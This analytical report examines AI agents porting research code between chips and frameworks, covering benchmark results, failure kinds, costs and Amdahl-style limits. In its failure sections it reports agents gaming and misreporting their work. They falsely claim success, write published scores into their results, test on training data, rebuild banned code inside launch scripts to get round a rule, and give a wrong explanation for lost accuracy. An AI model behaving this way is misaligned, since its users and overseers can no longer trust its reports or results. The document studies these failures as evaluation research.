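Customers stay with Nvidia partly because of CUDA's two decades of libraries and debugging tools, and partly because they have written so much of their own code for it. If agents can port that code cheaply, customers can more easily buy another company's chips. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* quotes people on both sides. Jeremy Nixon, founder of the startup Infinity, said his team had used agents to rebuild CUDA-like software for the chip company d-Matrix in about ten hours. He presented this as evidence that Nvidia's advantage was disappearing, but the article gives no figures for how much of CUDA the software covers or how fast it is.

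Bing Xu, whose last chip-software company was bought by Nvidia, replied that agents can produce code quickly but "verification is the biggest bottleneck". XStack supports this. The judges rejected 56 of the 102 results that reached the target number, so a company that relied on the score alone would have accepted more bad ports than good ones. Many of the 56 were rejected because the agent had broken the rules or run the wrong experiment.

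A missed fault could be serious. Shan and colleagues describe a bug in AMD's own software that made a model write fluent but wrong answers when it was handling few requests at once. The program had used a block of memory without first setting its contents. Neither a speed test nor a quick look at the text would have revealed the fault.

Chris Lattner, the creator of LLVM, called the excitement about agents replacing CUDA "very overblown". He argued that writing code is a small part of building software for chips, and that tuning it for production is harder. Agents also have few public examples of such work to learn from. Lattner's company, Modular, sells software that lets AI programs run on different chips, so agents that did this cheaply would compete with it. But the kernel results support him, and neither T2J-Bench nor XStack rewards an agent for making the ported code run faster.

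Shan and colleagues take a position between the two. They think agents help AMD make up for having fewer software engineers than Nvidia, but that the difficult work has moved to serving a model across many machines. AMD's optimisations often work individually but fail when combined.

Agents also need chips to test their code on. An AMD engineer working on this kind of software used to need a couple of machines. One engineer may now run dozens of agents, each needing its own GPUs, and according to Shan and colleagues, a shortage of machines is already slowing AMD down. AI companies have far more chips, but any that their agents use to test ports are unavailable for training, experiments or serving customers.

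## How do ports fail, and why do agents miss the failures?

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues reported on AI research projects that Claude Code had moved from GPUs to TPUs. Of the 70 runs, 53 failed, and 26 of those failures raised no error. An agent that counts every run without an error as a success would have missed about half of the failures.

### Ten projects, checked at five levels

Sun and colleagues collected 148 projects, narrowed them to 67 that showed no sign of being unusually hard to port, and picked ten of those at random across several research areas and expected difficulties. Each of the ten has an experiment small enough to run on a single chip, so these should be fairly easy ports.

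For each project, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, received the paper, the code and instructions. It kept the code in PyTorch and mainly used PyTorch/XLA, which runs PyTorch programs on TPUs by recording their operations and compiling them, much as JAX does.

1. The agent runs the original code on an Nvidia GPU to get a reference result.
2. It runs the same code unchanged on the TPU to see what breaks.
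3. It changes the code and tries again, recording before each attempt how far it expects to get.
4. Once a short run works, it compares the losses and scores with those from the GPU. If they differ by more than a set amount, it stops and asks a person whether to continue.
5. It does a full training run and reports which level the port has reached. Sun and colleagues then inspect the evidence themselves.

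The levels are:

- L0: the experiment runs to completion on the TPU.
- L1: how closely the numbers match the original's. This is a measurement with no pass mark.
- L2: the computation really happens on the TPU, without silently moving to the machine's ordinary processor and without hidden errors.
- L3: the paper's main claim still holds. If the original code misses that claim even on the GPU, the port has to match the GPU run.
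- L4: the port reaches L3 and also trains faster and more cheaply than the original did on the GPU.

Eight of the ten projects reached L3, and three of those also reached L4. CoFi, a method for shrinking language models, ran on the TPU, but its accuracy was 79.17% compared with 82.60% on the GPU, so it stopped at L2. BiLLM, another compression method, never completed a run. People stepped in 2.4 times per project on average, for example to approve a full run after a short run had raised a warning.

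The GPU runs were essential for judging the ports. LM-Steer, which steers a language model towards positive text, had a published score of 57.26%, but the original code scored only 27.95% on the GPU. The port scored 29.41%, which would have looked like a serious failure if compared only with the published score. Three of the eight successful ports matched original code that fell short of its paper in this way.

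The count of 53 failed runs overstates how badly the agent did. Ten of the 70 runs used the original GPU code, which had little chance of working on a TPU, and many of the others were ordinary debugging. The agent's predictions before it ran anything were too optimistic, and 40 of 57 attempts fell short of the predicted level. Its final reports were much better, and in the nine projects that finished, it never claimed a higher level than Sun and colleagues measured. But its instructions defined the levels and required a comparison with the GPU, which may have made it more careful than usual.

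### A port that trained differently on four chips

Sun and colleagues also looked at a port where the instructions did not require that comparison before the full run. The project was LoRA+, a method for adapting a language model to a new task with little compute. The LoRA+ paper reports an accuracy of 86.5%, against 85.6% for an older method, LoRA.

The LoRA+ port reached 86.54% on one TPU chip, almost exactly the GPU's 86.53%, but only 84.89% on four chips. The program finished without an error or a warning, and the agent reported success. A researcher who trusted this port would have concluded that LoRA+ was worse than the method it was supposed to improve on.

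The likely cause is a change in the order of two operations. At each training step, the program calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that determines how to adjust each weight. It then clips the gradient, which means that if the gradient's length is more than 1, the program scales it down to 1. This prevents an unusual batch of examples from changing the model too much. For a gradient g of length ‖g‖,

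clip(g) = g × min(1, 1/‖g‖)

Each step uses 32 examples. The GPU averages the gradient over all 32 and clips the result. In the four-chip port, each chip had eight examples and clipped its own gradient before the chips averaged their results. If g₁ to g₄ are the gradients on the four chips, the two calculations are:

- GPU: clip((g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄) / 4)
- Four-chip port: (clip(g₁) + clip(g₂) + clip(g₃) + clip(g₄)) / 4

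Take a model with a single weight, so that each gradient is one number, and suppose one chip has some unusual examples.

| | Chip 1 | Chip 2 | Chip 3 | Chip 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gradients | 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Gradients clipped on each chip | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The original gradients average 0.5, which is within the limit, so the GPU uses that value unchanged. The port uses −0.5, so it moves the weight the same distance in the wrong direction.

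In a model with many weights, clipping first will more often make the step too small. Suppose the four gradients each have length 3 and are at right angles to one another. Their average has length 1.5, which the GPU clips to 1. If each chip clips its gradient before averaging, the average has length 0.5, so the model takes half the step. The order makes no difference when all four gradients are identical, so a simple test with identical gradients could miss the fault.

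The agent had kept the batch size and every other training setting the same. The fault came from an old version of a library the project used, which had no special code for clipping on several TPU chips. When asked about the lower accuracy, the agent blamed the TPU's coarser rounding. That cannot be right, because the one-chip run used the same rounding and matched the GPU.

Sun and colleagues call the clipping order only "a plausible explanation" for the drop in accuracy, and they report no four-chip run with the order corrected. They also ran each version only once. But the drop is probably real, since the four-chip port was less accurate than the GPU version at all 73 measured points.

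### Five kinds of failure

The failures in these studies fall into five kinds.

- A crash stops the program. In Sun and colleagues' study, the usual causes were outdated libraries and code that assumed an Nvidia GPU. A crash normally gives the agent an error message to work from.
- A port can run the wrong experiment. An agent porting nanoGPT, for instance, might train the small Shakespeare example meant for beginners and leave out the full GPT-2 run. Another might train the right model and never run the main evaluation.
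- A loss of fidelity means that the port runs the right experiment but computes something different. The CoFi port at one stage kept using old copies of the model's weights, and the port of MELoRA, a fine-tuning method, failed to reload its best saved model. Neither raised an error.
- An inefficient port gives acceptable results too slowly. Repeated compiling, for example, can make a training step tens of times slower.
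- A false success is a wrong report about the port, so it can hide any of the other four.

Inefficiency was the most common silent failure in Sun and colleagues' study. The way PyTorch/XLA records and compiles operations caused 13 failures across seven projects, none of which raised an error. The agent could notice these failures from how long the code took to run. In one project, it saw that each batch was taking 6.5 seconds, calculated that the evaluation would need about 12 hours, and stopped. When the numbers drifted from the original's, the agent never stopped on its own, so the short comparison with the GPU or a later check had to catch the drift.

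XStack shows how often some of the other kinds of failure occur when agents change both the framework and the chip. In the first phase, 110 of the 140 attempts failed. Cai and colleagues had an AI judge sort the failures by reading each run's results, log and code. It attributed 27% to a wrong or incomplete experiment and 47% to faults in the ported code, including crashes, runs that never ended and results that missed the target. In the remaining quarter, the port reached the target number but other judges rejected the result.

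The mix of failures depends heavily on the model. GLM-5.3-Flash crashed on 11 of the 20 projects in the first phase, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash crashed on one. DeepSeek's ports reached the target on 15 projects over the two phases, but the judges rejected about half of these, mostly for cheating.

The judges rejected 56 of the 102 results that reached the target, for various reasons. One agent had written the published score into its results next to its own, and another had tested its model on the data used to train it. In 21 of the rejected results, all from the second phase, agents got round the ban on changing their ported code by rebuilding it inside the script that starts the training. An ordinary engineer would not face that ban, but even without those cases, the judges still rejected 35 of 81 results.

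### Why agents report success

Feng and colleagues found that every system tested on the first version of T2J-Bench overstated its success rate, by between 66.6 and 97.8 percentage points. The system with the largest gap claimed success on nearly every port and passed almost none. In one case, Claude Code finished without an error and reported that its training program worked from end to end, but the evaluator could not find a converted project.

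These agents didn't know exactly what the evaluator would test. An agent might have passed every check it thought of and still failed because it gave an output a different name from the one the evaluator checked for. The gap therefore reflects both poor checking by the agents and requirements they could not see.

Agents make similar false claims in other work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes tests on AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps in which a program inspects the database to check whether the agent has done the task. Among agents that announce when they have finished, 75.8% of failures were false claims of success. These claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents stopped after only a brief look around. AI judges often missed them because they took a confident closing message as evidence that the work was complete. Agents that review each other's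 ports could make the same mistake if they rely on the written report.

In XStack, agents often submitted work without running the check that would have exposed a fault. GPT-5.6-sol estimated that the full nanochat experiment would take a few hours and submitted its port without running the experiment. Muse Spark 1.3 did run the full experiment for LoRA and got a score far below the paper's, but described its port as "fully validated". Claude Opus 5 habitually checked its score against the published one, which probably contributed to its higher pass rate, though it may also write better ports.

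Comparing a port with the original takes judgment because training involves randomness. In Sun and colleagues' study, differences between the short GPU and TPU runs triggered seven stops, and six were false alarms. One false alarm occurred because the TPU's loss was 7.15% lower than the GPU's, which is normally an improvement. Another came from CoFi, which trains a small model to imitate a larger "teacher". The two runs used separately trained teachers, and the difference in loss fell from 5.3% to 0.29% when they shared one. The only correct alarm also came from CoFi, where the losses were 13% and 24% too high because of the old copies of the weights and a function that gave different results on the TPU.

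A tighter limit would catch more faults but raise more false alarms. LM-Steer's scores differed partly because the program picks each word at random. Sun and colleagues avoided this randomness and got clearer answers by comparing the probabilities the program assigned to the next word, which matched.

Other agents can also search for differences that the porting agent missed. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) first checks whether the new technology has replaced the old one, then runs a fixed set of tests. Six coding agents then get both versions of the program and an hour each to write tests on which the two behave differently. This could uncover faults that nobody thought to test for, but it would have exposed the LoRA+ fault only if one of the agents had run the training on several chips.

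### Why agents can rebuild a large program but fail a four-hour conversion

The time a task would take a person doesn't determine whether an agent can do it. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree almost perfectly, a job that would take a person weeks, but the best agent in the first version of T2J-Bench failed most of its conversions, which would take an expert about 4.4 hours each.

One explanation is that the agents rebuilding gotree had a better oracle, because they could see many of the real tests in MirrorCode. The agents in T2J-Bench had the original PyTorch program, but Feng and colleagues' instructions left out the evaluator's tests, so the agents had to decide what to compare and how close a match to require.

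Relative to the size of the job, the agents in T2J-Bench spent a similar amount of time to the attempt at gotree, which weakens the rival explanation that they simply made too little effort. They spent about 16 minutes on a conversion, or about 6% of the 4.4 hours an expert would need. The attempt at gotree lasted 14 hours, more than 50 times as long, but gotree is a much larger job. According to Clark, METR and Epoch AI believe a person would need 2 to 17 weeks for it, so 14 hours is between 2% and 18% of that time.

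Effort matters when agents have good tests. *Links for 2026-04-12* (axisofordinary, 2026) quotes Epoch AI's observation that agents on harder MirrorCode programs were still making progress when they ran out of tokens. In XStack, the pass rate rose by about 25 percentage points for every tenfold increase in an agent's cost, but that trend comes from only seven agents, and the expensive ones also tend to be stronger models. Working time was a poor guide to success. GLM-5.3-Flash spent an average of 12.6 hours on each project and passed five, whereas GPT-5.6-sol spent one hour and passed nine.

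The newer version of T2J-Bench is a better test because Feng and colleagues gave the same model more time both with and without a systematic comparison against the original. The table shows Claude Opus 5's average scores in two scaffolds.

| Scaffold and method | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, ordinary work | 0.649 | 0.658 |
| Claude Code, comparing with the original | 0.662 | 0.723 |
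| OpenCode, ordinary work | 0.676 | 0.628 |
| OpenCode, comparing with the original | 0.632 | 0.706 |

A second round helped much more when agents had feedback from the comparison, raising the score by 0.061 in Claude Code and 0.074 in OpenCode. Without the comparison, a third round brought the cost in Claude Code close to that of two rounds with it, but scores were still only about 0.66 in Claude Code and 0.60 in OpenCode.

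Running the original beside the port mostly helped agents fix the faults that this comparison could reveal. In Claude Code, the number of ports with wrongly shaped outputs fell from 7.3 to 1 out of 63, averaged over three runs, and failures in generating text fell from 29.7 to 23. But the number of ports whose weights had the wrong names or arrangement rose slightly, from 28.7 to 30. The comparison doesn't necessarily expose these differences, since a program can organise its weights differently and still give the right answer.

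These results favour the oracle explanation, with two qualifications. First, the comparison made agents check systematically and use what they found, but it gave them no new information about what the port should do, because agents doing ordinary work could also run the original program. Some of the gain may also come from splitting the work between agents that diagnosed, changed and verified the code. Second, even the best score, 0.723, was well below the 0.98 that the reference ports achieve, so better feedback removed only a small part of the difficulty.

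A poor oracle can also lead agents to stop early, as seems to have happened in Yang and colleagues' ProgramBench. A larger budget may make little difference to an agent that stops after 16 minutes.

The low pass rate on the first version of T2J-Bench is weak evidence that agents could not translate the models, because the benchmark tested something narrower than its name suggests. Its instructions told agents to keep the original PyTorch model and put a JAX "wrapper" around it, and explicitly told them not to rewrite the model in JAX. Many of the failures that Feng and colleagues list concern the connection between the two frameworks, such as passing one framework's data to a function that accepts only the other's. Others concern details of the expected output. For example, one port returned a loss of 0.245 instead of the expected 12.49 because it supplied the loss for a particular training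 method rather than the model's ordinary loss.

In XStack's second phase, telling agents which experiment the evaluators wanted raised the number of passes from 30 to 44, which gives some idea of how much hidden requirements matter. The agents could no longer repair the rest of their code by then, so an agent that had known from the start might have done better.

None of these studies varied the visible tests and the budget independently. The most informative experiment would give agents the same conversions with and without the evaluator's tests, at a small and a large budget, and score the results on separate hidden tests. Until someone runs it, forecasters should be careful about inferring a time horizon from a successful port. An agent that completes months of human work with a ready-made test suite may still fail at a task that would take a person an afternoon if it has to find out for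 itself whether the result is right, as research engineers often do.

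## What does an accepted port cost?

An agent charges the same for a failed port as for a good one, and somebody then has to pay to tell them apart. A simple formula gives the cost of a port that is good enough to accept:

C = (A + V) / p + H

A is the agent's cost per attempt, V is the cost of running and checking the result, p is the share of attempts that pass, and H is the cost of human time per accepted port.

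The division by p comes from Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of succeeding, a user needs 1/p attempts on average to get one success, so each success from a model that succeeds half the time costs, on average, twice the price of an attempt. Erol and colleagues mostly studied short questions with known answers, where checking costs almost nothing, but for ports, V and H can be larger than A.

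### A cheap agent and an expensive one

In XStack, Claude Opus 5 cost $92 per project and passed 75% of projects, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $1.90 per project and passed 40%. Without V and H, an accepted port cost about $123 with Opus 5 and about $4.70 with Flash.

The two agents used fairly similar numbers of tokens per project, 156 million for Opus 5 and 106 million for DeepSeek. Most of the difference in cost comes from the price per token. Agents in XStack reread almost all their input from a cache, and at the September 2026 list prices that Cai and colleagues used, a million cached tokens cost 50 cents with Opus 5 and 0.6 cents with DeepSeek.

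These are averages over 20 projects, so a user with one project can't rely on them. Each agent tried each project once, so a 75% pass rate could mean that Opus 5 would always succeed on 15 projects and never on the other five. Retrying one of those five would only waste money. When a model has no chance of success, the cost in Erol and colleagues' framework is infinite, and the user's best option is to pay an expert.

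### Who catches the false successes?

Only eight of the 15 DeepSeek ports that reached the target number were valid, compared with 15 of 19 for Opus 5. A user who looked only at that number would think each DeepSeek port had cost $2.50, but nearly half of the ports would be invalid. Some of the invalid DeepSeek ports broke rules that matter only in the benchmark.

If a person reviews every port that reaches the target, DeepSeek's user pays for 15 reviews to get eight good ports, or 1.9 reviews per good port, while Opus 5's user pays for 1.3. On these figures, Opus 5 is cheaper if a review costs more than about $194, or roughly two hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour.

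Reviewers also make mistakes. If they miss one bad port in ten, DeepSeek's user gets about one bad port for every 11 good ones, and Opus 5's user gets about one for every 38. A bad port can cost far more than the tokens used to produce it if researchers draw conclusions from its results.

### The cost of chip time

The 140 attempts in XStack used 22,802 TPU chip-hours, an average of 163 each. The evaluators' full training runs took more than twice as much chip time as the agents' own work. Nearly three quarters of the total was on v6e chips, which Google Cloud rents for $1.35 an hour on its "flex-start" plan. At that price, the chip time for an average attempt would cost about $220, compared with $18 for tokens.

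Adding $220 to the cost of each attempt reverses the ranking of the two agents.

| | Claude Opus 5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | $92 | $1.90 |
| Pass rate | 75% | 40% |
| Tokens per accepted port | $123 | $4.70 |
| Tokens and chip time per accepted port | $416 | $555 |

The last row is a rough estimate because it assumes the average chip time for both agents, and some of the other chips cost more than the v6e. But the ranking changes once running and checking cost more than about $100 per attempt. Above that, the agent with cheaper tokens wastes more money on chips for failed attempts than it saves on tokens.

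A company might try the cheap agent, DeepSeek, first and use Opus 5 only where DeepSeek fails. Together they passed 16 projects, one more than Opus 5 alone. At average prices, this approach would cost $71 in tokens per accepted port, compared with $123 for Opus 5 alone. With chip time included, it would cost about $511 per accepted port, because the company would have to run and check 32 attempts to get 16 ports. Trying the cheap agent first makes sense when checking is cheap, as it is for a program with a good test suite.

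XStack's projects are small enough to train in a few hours. Checking a port by this method costs more as the training run gets larger, whereas the cost of running the agent depends more on the code. An AI company could hardly repeat the full training of its largest model to check a port, so it would have to rely on smaller runs. Faults that appear only at scale can go undetected in smaller runs, as happened with LoRA+, where the one-chip run didn't reveal a fault that occurred on four chips.

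### What it cost to move ten projects

Sun and colleagues report much lower token costs for their ten ports, which changed the chip but not the framework. Costs ranged from $2.00 to $22.55 per project, with a median of $9.74, and the median migration took 1.88 hours, excluding time spent waiting for people. The ten ports cost about $108 in total and eight succeeded, which works out to about $13.50 in tokens per successful port.

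People intervened 24 times, or three times per accepted port. Sun and colleagues did not report how long the interventions took. If each took ten minutes at $100 an hour, their labor cost $50 per accepted port, nearly four times as much as the tokens. Some interventions were worth far more than they cost. For example, a warning about LM-Steer's running time led to changes that cut the estimate from 14.4 hours to four.

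Once a port worked, a full training run on the TPU cost between 0.47 and 3.6 times as much as on the GPU. Five of the nine completed runs cost less on the TPU and four cost more. The highest ratio matters little because it comes from a four-minute run that cost eight cents. The increase was more serious for ZO-Bench, a set of methods for fine-tuning language models with less memory, which cost $3.27 on the GPU and $6.77 on the TPU.

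These figures exclude failed attempts and checks, so they aren't enough to show whether a port saves money. For MEND, a method for editing what a language model has learned, a run cost $3.43 on the GPU and $2.36 on the TPU. The saving of $1.07 per run would cover the $7.29 spent on tokens after seven runs. If the port also took an hour of an engineer's time at $100, recovering the cost would take about 100 runs. Few researchers train the same small model that often, but companies that retrain a model every day would recover the cost in a few months.

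The agent did not tune its ports for speed, and seven of the nine completed runs kept the TPU busy less than a quarter of the time. Better supporting software can also lower the cost. On a GPT-2 experiment from the LoRA+ paper, TorchTPU lowered the cost of a run to $2.37, compared with $3.14 on the GPU. The agent had to write only 28 lines of executable code. Accuracy was 0.16 percentage points lower than on the GPU and narrowly missed the study's standard, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

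### Does spending more buy more success?

In XStack's trend, the share of ports accepted rises by about 25 percentage points for every tenfold increase in token cost. Going from 25% to 50% therefore multiplies the cost by ten but only doubles the number of accepted ports, so each accepted port costs five times as much. Individual agents can be far from this trend. Muse Spark 1.3, for example, cost more than seven times as much as DeepSeek but passed half as many projects.

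The results in the first version of T2J-Bench don't conflict with XStack's. Among the main systems that Feng and colleagues compared, token use varied 4.7-fold and the pass rate only 2.2-fold. These returns seem weaker than XStack's because 2.2-fold is a ratio, while XStack's figures are in percentage points. If the top of the range is the best agent's 28.9%, the bottom is about 13%, a gap of 16 points. XStack's line predicts 17 points for a 4.7-fold increase in cost. The match is partly luck, since one study counts tokens and the other counts dollars.

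Neither comparison shows what happens when a user spends more on the same model. Opus 5 and DeepSeek are different models with different training, so Opus 5's results don't show how DeepSeek would perform with 48 times as many tokens. T2J-Bench includes one model at two levels of token use. The model passed 28.9% of the 45 conversions with 2.71 million tokens and 26.7% with 6.22 million, a difference of one conversion. The systems also differed in their tools and in how they retried after errors, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of using more tokens.

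Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 real bug reports, then ranked each model's four runs on a problem by cost. Success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, and in the expensive runs agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. This shows that a high cost doesn't indicate a good result, but it doesn't prove that a larger budget is useless, because a run can become expensive when the agent is already in trouble.

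Using more tokens helps when the user can reliably tell which attempt worked. In *FC-SWE* (2026), one model retried each of 500 software tasks until it succeeded or reached a limit on attempts. It solved 50% with up to five attempts, using 8.22 million tokens per task, and 60% with up to ten, using 13.57 million. A version trained to make better use of its failures reached 60% with 5.08 million. These token counts apply only if the user recognises the first success and stops there. For a research port, recognising success may take a full training run.

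In XStack, accepted ports also cost more in the second phase than in the first. Opus 5 passed 12 projects in the first phase at $82 each. In the second phase, it retried the projects it had failed and passed three more for another $855, or $285 each. These projects were the hardest for it. The agent also received better instructions in the second phase, so spending alone does not explain the additional passes.

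How an agent uses its tokens can matter as much as how many it has. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), which reviews research on token spending, cites a study in which the cost of a finished feature varied about 2.5-fold between scaffolds running the same model. In another study, developers removed 38% of the text that an agent's tools returned, and the cost rose by 6.8% because the agent took extra turns to look for what was missing.

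### Costs that come later

None of these studies tracked a port after it was accepted. If the original project keeps changing, somebody has to update the port or let it fall behind. The port may also be harder to maintain than the original, since 16 of XStack's 44 accepted ports were longer than the code they replaced. Others were very short because they omitted features. The accepted ports of x-transformers and HSTU, for instance, kept what the main experiment needed and dropped many of the original libraries' options. A researcher who later wants one of those options will have to port it.

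The $251 price for porting gotree did not include the work of building its tests. Published prices for larger projects, such as Bun's $165,000, have similar gaps.

Waiting for a review can cost more than any of this. One of XStack's machines has 32 v5p chips. At $2.10 per chip-hour on Google's flex-start plan, the machine costs about $67 an hour, so keeping it reserved but idle during a five-day review would cost about $8,000. Bloomberg's reviews often took far longer, but they didn't leave any chips idle.

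### What falling prices change

Tokens are getting cheaper quickly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that the price of a token halves every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. The price of a given level of performance falls faster, because newer, smaller models can match older, larger ones. Epoch AI found that this price had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test, but doubted that the fastest declines would last.

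The cost of an accepted port will fall more slowly than token prices. Opus 5's tokens and chip time cost $416, and an hour of an engineer's time at $100 brings the total to $516. If tokens became ten times cheaper and nothing else changed, the total would fall by 21%, to about $406. Raising the pass rate from 75% to 95% at today's prices would save almost as much.

Users may also spend the savings on harder ports. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, point out that much of the recent progress on benchmarks required more expensive models. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning mainly teaches models to use longer outputs well, so users pay for the improvement every time they run the model. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching any given level of ability soon falls. If Ord and Epoch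 AI are both right, ports that agents can barely do will stay expensive, but a given port will become cheap within about a year of agents first managing it.

If tokens were cheaper, teams could also afford more checking by AI, which would save reviewers some time, but the training runs that show whether a port works would take just as long.

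## How much of AI research engineering resembles a port?

A port suits an agent when the original program is a clear specification, the result is easy to check, and the job needs few new ideas. Other research engineering tasks vary widely in how much they share these properties.

### What the work consists of

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers. They described a loop of forming hypotheses, designing and coding experiments, running them and analysing the results. The loop often contains smaller ones, since a researcher who hits a bug has to form and test hypotheses about its cause. Six stressed that planning was vital, but it seemed to take them little time, while engineering and debugging took a great deal.

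The entry for computer researchers in O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs, is too vague to track automation. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. A summary by Envisioning names the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. "Run", for example, includes watching training runs and fixing those that go wrong, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping finished models available to users.

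Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. It calls these ratings quite subjective, and they measure how much AI already does, not how closely a task resembles a port. The table below instead gives judgments of some common tasks on the three properties, drawing on Owen's interviews and Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research.

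| Task | Clear specification? | Cheap to check? | Needs new ideas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a well-specified internal tool | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Writing a faster version of a known architecture | Yes | Yes, at small scale | Sometimes |
| Fixing a crash | Yes | Yes, if it is reproducible | Rarely |
| Fixing wrong results that raise no error | Partly | Often not | Sometimes |
| Tuning a full-scale training run | Partly | No | Sometimes |
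| Building training environments | Partly | Doubtful | Sometimes |
| Collecting and preparing data | Partly | Doubtful | Sometimes |
| Choosing experiments | No | No | Often |
| Interpreting results | No | No | Often |

### Tasks close to porting

Greenblatt picks out the parts of AI R&D that an agent can check easily and cheaply and that need no ideas beyond those already on the internet. One is writing an optimised version of an architecture or experiment from an exact description. The agent can compare its version at small scale with a slow version known to be correct. This is almost a port, with the slow version as the original program.

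Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports a similar test. Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

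Greenblatt also includes building straightforward tools for researchers, optimising some AI applications, and experimenting with prompts and scaffolds where there is a good benchmark that takes few resources to run. Very small training experiments might qualify too, although he suspects a shortage of good ideas would limit their value.

Debugging resembles porting when the failure is obvious. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect two to three days. Results were easy to check because a job either crashed or kept running.

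Many research bugs give no such signal. Three of Owen's interviewees warned that unexpected behaviour without an error message could be harder to debug, and one thought help with such bugs would be "infinitely more useful". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

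### Tasks far from porting

Tuning a full-scale training run resembles ordinary optimisation, except that checking a change may require an expensive run. Some changes also alter what the program computes. For example, engineers can let parts of a training system continue without waiting for the slowest, so some updates use slightly outdated weights. The new program is then not meant to match the old one exactly, and someone has to decide whether the extra speed is worth any loss of quality.

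Monitoring a run is a separate job from tuning it. Owen's interviewees described monitoring as repetitive and time-consuming, which makes it attractive to automate, but a missed fault can be costly. One interviewee added that much of the work on large clusters never appears in research papers, so models have few examples to learn from.

Choosing experiments and interpreting results resemble porting least. They have no original program to match, and a researcher may not find out for months whether a choice was good. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of research taste, separates these skills from implementation by having the tested model propose experiments and interpret the results while a fixed agent does all the coding.

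The two kinds of work are harder to separate in practice. Two of Owen's interviewees thought researchers might need to know the details of an implementation to interpret its results. One said that writing the code yourself and keeping track of every decision was part of doing good research. If so, handing the coding to an agent saves some time but makes the later analysis harder.

### Two doubtful cases

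Greenblatt is unsure how to classify building training environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on during reinforcement learning. Agents can produce them in bulk. An AI company employee at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe had used internal tools to generate about a thousand, far more than he could have made himself.

Greenblatt points out that it isn't easy to verify that a training environment is reasonable, and that nobody knows how much harm it does if a fairly large share are flawed. If the harm is small, companies can treat building environments as easily checked work and generate as many as they like. If models learn bad habits from flawed environments, people will have to inspect the environments or build better ways to test them.

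His other doubtful case is collecting and processing data. A program that converts files to a new format is easy to check, but finding out whether a new mixture of data produces a better model requires training a model on it.

Greenblatt thinks that not much of today's AI R&D is straightforwardly both easy to check and free of new ideas. Building infrastructure and making code more efficient come closer but usually don't fully meet both conditions. He expects very strong performance on such tasks to bring a moderate speed-up before something else holds companies back, though he isn't confident about how much of the work they make up.

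### How large is the port-like share?

One of Owen's interviewees estimated that an agent able to implement and run well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Both were guessing in 2024 about an agent that did not yet exist. Well-defined experiments also include work that does not resemble a port.

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). They tended to delegate self-contained, easily verified work to AI and to keep design decisions and questions of taste for themselves. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. By August 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Chan, Winter and colleagues, AI was completing 26% of the company's R&D work with only high-level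 supervision, up from 1% in March.

Neither figure measures the share of work that resembles a port, because people still do port-like work when a model is weak, and a strong model also does work that is nothing like a port. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks at Anthropic reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged success.

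A better estimate would need records of how staff spend their time. In their earlier paper on measuring automation, Chan and colleagues recommended that companies collect these records. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, most of them outside AI companies, how they divided their working time, but did not analyse the answers in its report. Any value for the port-like share is therefore an assumption.

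### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a project takes time T, and a share s of that time goes on port-like work. AI makes this work k times faster and leaves everything else as it was. The port-like work now takes sT/k and the rest still takes (1 − s)T. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

speedup = T / ((1 − s)T + sT/k) = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

As k grows, s/k shrinks towards zero, so the speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − s). This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors.

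| Port-like share of the work (s) | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

If 30% of a project's work is port-like, making that work ten times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1.37, and making it instantaneous raises that only to 1.43. Sumner spent 11 days supervising the Bun port, which he estimates would have taken about 750 working days by hand, or 68 times as long. Even if every port-like task went that well and needed no repairs afterwards, the whole project would speed up by a factor of only 1.42.

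Better porting results are mostly evidence about k, the speedup on port-like work. Once k is around ten, the overall speedup depends far more on s, the port-like share of the work, which porting benchmarks do not measure. At k = 10, raising s from 30% to 50% increases the overall speedup from 1.37 to 1.82, a larger gain than any further improvement at porting could produce.

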